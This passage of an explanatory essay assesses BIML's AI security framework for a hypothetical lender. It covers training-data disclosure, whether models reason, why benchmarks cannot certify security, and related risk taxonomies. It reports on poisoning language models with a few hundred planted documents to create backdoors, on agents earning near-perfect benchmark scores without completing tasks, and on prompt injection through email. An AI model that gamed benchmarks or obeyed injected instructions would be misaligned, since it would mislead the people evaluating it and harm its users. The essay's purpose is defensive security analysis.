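The lender could learn from a summary of this kind whether the maker trains on customers' data, which would settle one of the lender's three assumptions, at least for that model. The summary would also show whether Reddit was a major source, but not whether the maker removed comment sections, where Graf and colleagues found that strangers could plant text. It might also omit a small website with 250 poisoned pages, which could easily fall outside the top 10%.

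The summaries also cover only part of recursive pollution. A company has to declare text that it generated on purpose, but it may not know how much of the web text it collected came from someone else's chatbot. BIML was most worried about this second kind of pollution. Disclosure therefore helps customers much more with questions about sources and permission than with hidden errors and backdoors.

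### Do these models reason?

McGraw told Farrow that language models "are not things that reason" and called them predictors of bags of words. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa wrote that a model's output may look like the result of logic and understanding but isn't.

This is difficult to reconcile with what happened in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). One can still define reasoning as something only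 people do, but then we can infer little from the word about what a model can achieve.

The mistake affects how to use BIML's list. In their discussion of improper use, Farrow asked whether medicine is really about word prediction, and McGraw agreed that this was a reason not to use language models there. The same argument would have ruled out mathematics. In a design review, it is more useful to ask whether someone can catch the model's errors in time. A computer can check an entire formal proof, but nobody has an equivalent check for medical advice, so caution is still sensible there, whether or not the model reasons.

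### Can anyone measure security?

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) returned to the lack of metrics in May 2026 with *No Security Meter for AI*, which argues that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is secure. Publication contaminates benchmarks, and each one covers only a narrow set of tasks. The paper's announcement cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any tasks.

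BIML argues that better benchmarks wouldn't be enough because security is a property of a whole system. The same model can be safe in a program that only drafts letters and dangerous in one that can also send money. Being good at security work doesn't make a model secure either, since a model that excels at finding flaws in other people's programs may still obey a malicious instruction in an email. McGraw made a similar point to Fortune (2026), which reported that experts still disagreed about what it means to measure the security of an AI system.

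BIML compares AI security in 2026 to software security in 1998. Companies in 1998 concentrated on buffer overflows and break-in tests, much as they now concentrate on prompt injection (malicious instructions in a model's input) and red teaming. Over the following decades, software developers didn't find a way to measure security directly, but they learned to judge how a company builds its software. They used tools such as the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which compares a company's security activities with those of other companies. BIML thinks a similar approach will "probably" work for AI, along with cleaner training data.

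This is a good argument against treating a score as a certificate. But judging the process is also indirect, since a company can carry out every recommended activity and still release a flawed system. It also brings back the black box problem, because the lender can't watch a foundation model's maker assemble datasets or review test results, and can judge the maker's process only from what the maker discloses.

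Testing is something the lender can do for itself. Suppose it sends the model 3,000 realistic letters and finds no case where a summary reveals another customer's details. If the letters are a random sample of what applicants write, the lender can be 95% confident that the true failure rate *p* is below about one in 1,000, because

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\text{gives}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}$$

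The result puts a limit on accidental failures, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, who will deliberately write letters unlike the ones in the test. The lender can repeat the test whenever the maker changes the model, whereas last year's audit of the maker's process might not cover the new version.

Tests can also correct a design review. Souly and colleagues showed that, for simple backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the fraction of poisoned data, which BIML had advised reviewers to consider. Reviewers could not have established this by discussing a diagram. Tests can also guide the choice of defences. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests applied to Meta's Llama 3 models, separates the risk that somebody uses a model to attack others from the risks to people who build or use applications with it. Its developers then released guardrails,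 programs that filter what goes into and out of a model, to reduce the risks they had measured.

McGraw told Farrow that "you cannot pen test your way to security", the same objection he made to "penetrate and patch" in the 1990s. But a successful break-in is often the quickest way to persuade a manager to pay for a better design.

### Who uses BIML's work now?

Several newer frameworks also organise risks by the parts of a system. Three of them have quite different connections to BIML.

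Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, divide a system into an input module, a language model, an output module and a "toolchain" of software for development and deployment. The MIT AI Risk Repository, in a 2024 entry of the same title, counts 12 risks and 44 more specific topics in this taxonomy. Like BIML, Cui and colleagues include problems that need no attacker, such as an ordinary user asking about an unsafe subject. They also include infrastructure, which BIML mostly set aside, in the toolchain. Their paper appeared in the same month as BIML's second report, so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

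Google publishes a list of AI risks that gives controls for each and states who can apply them. For example, both a model's creators and the companies that use it can apply controls against tampering with the software that deploys the model. This helps in practice with the black box that BIML describes, because customers can see which risks they have to leave to the maker. Both Google's list and BIML's cover a system from its data to its deployment, but that is an obvious arrangement and isn't evidence that one influenced the other.

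The research organisation RAND names BIML in its security guidance, which matches controls to threats from several catalogues. The guidance lists BIML's "input extraction" and "data extraction" beside its advice to encrypt data travelling between models and applications. Both terms come from BIML's grid of six attacks, not from either of its long lists of risks.

The match is also poor. In BIML's example of the patient and the recommended dose, encrypting the connection would stop people from intercepting the medical record on its way to the model, but not from drawing conclusions from the dose once the hospital published it.
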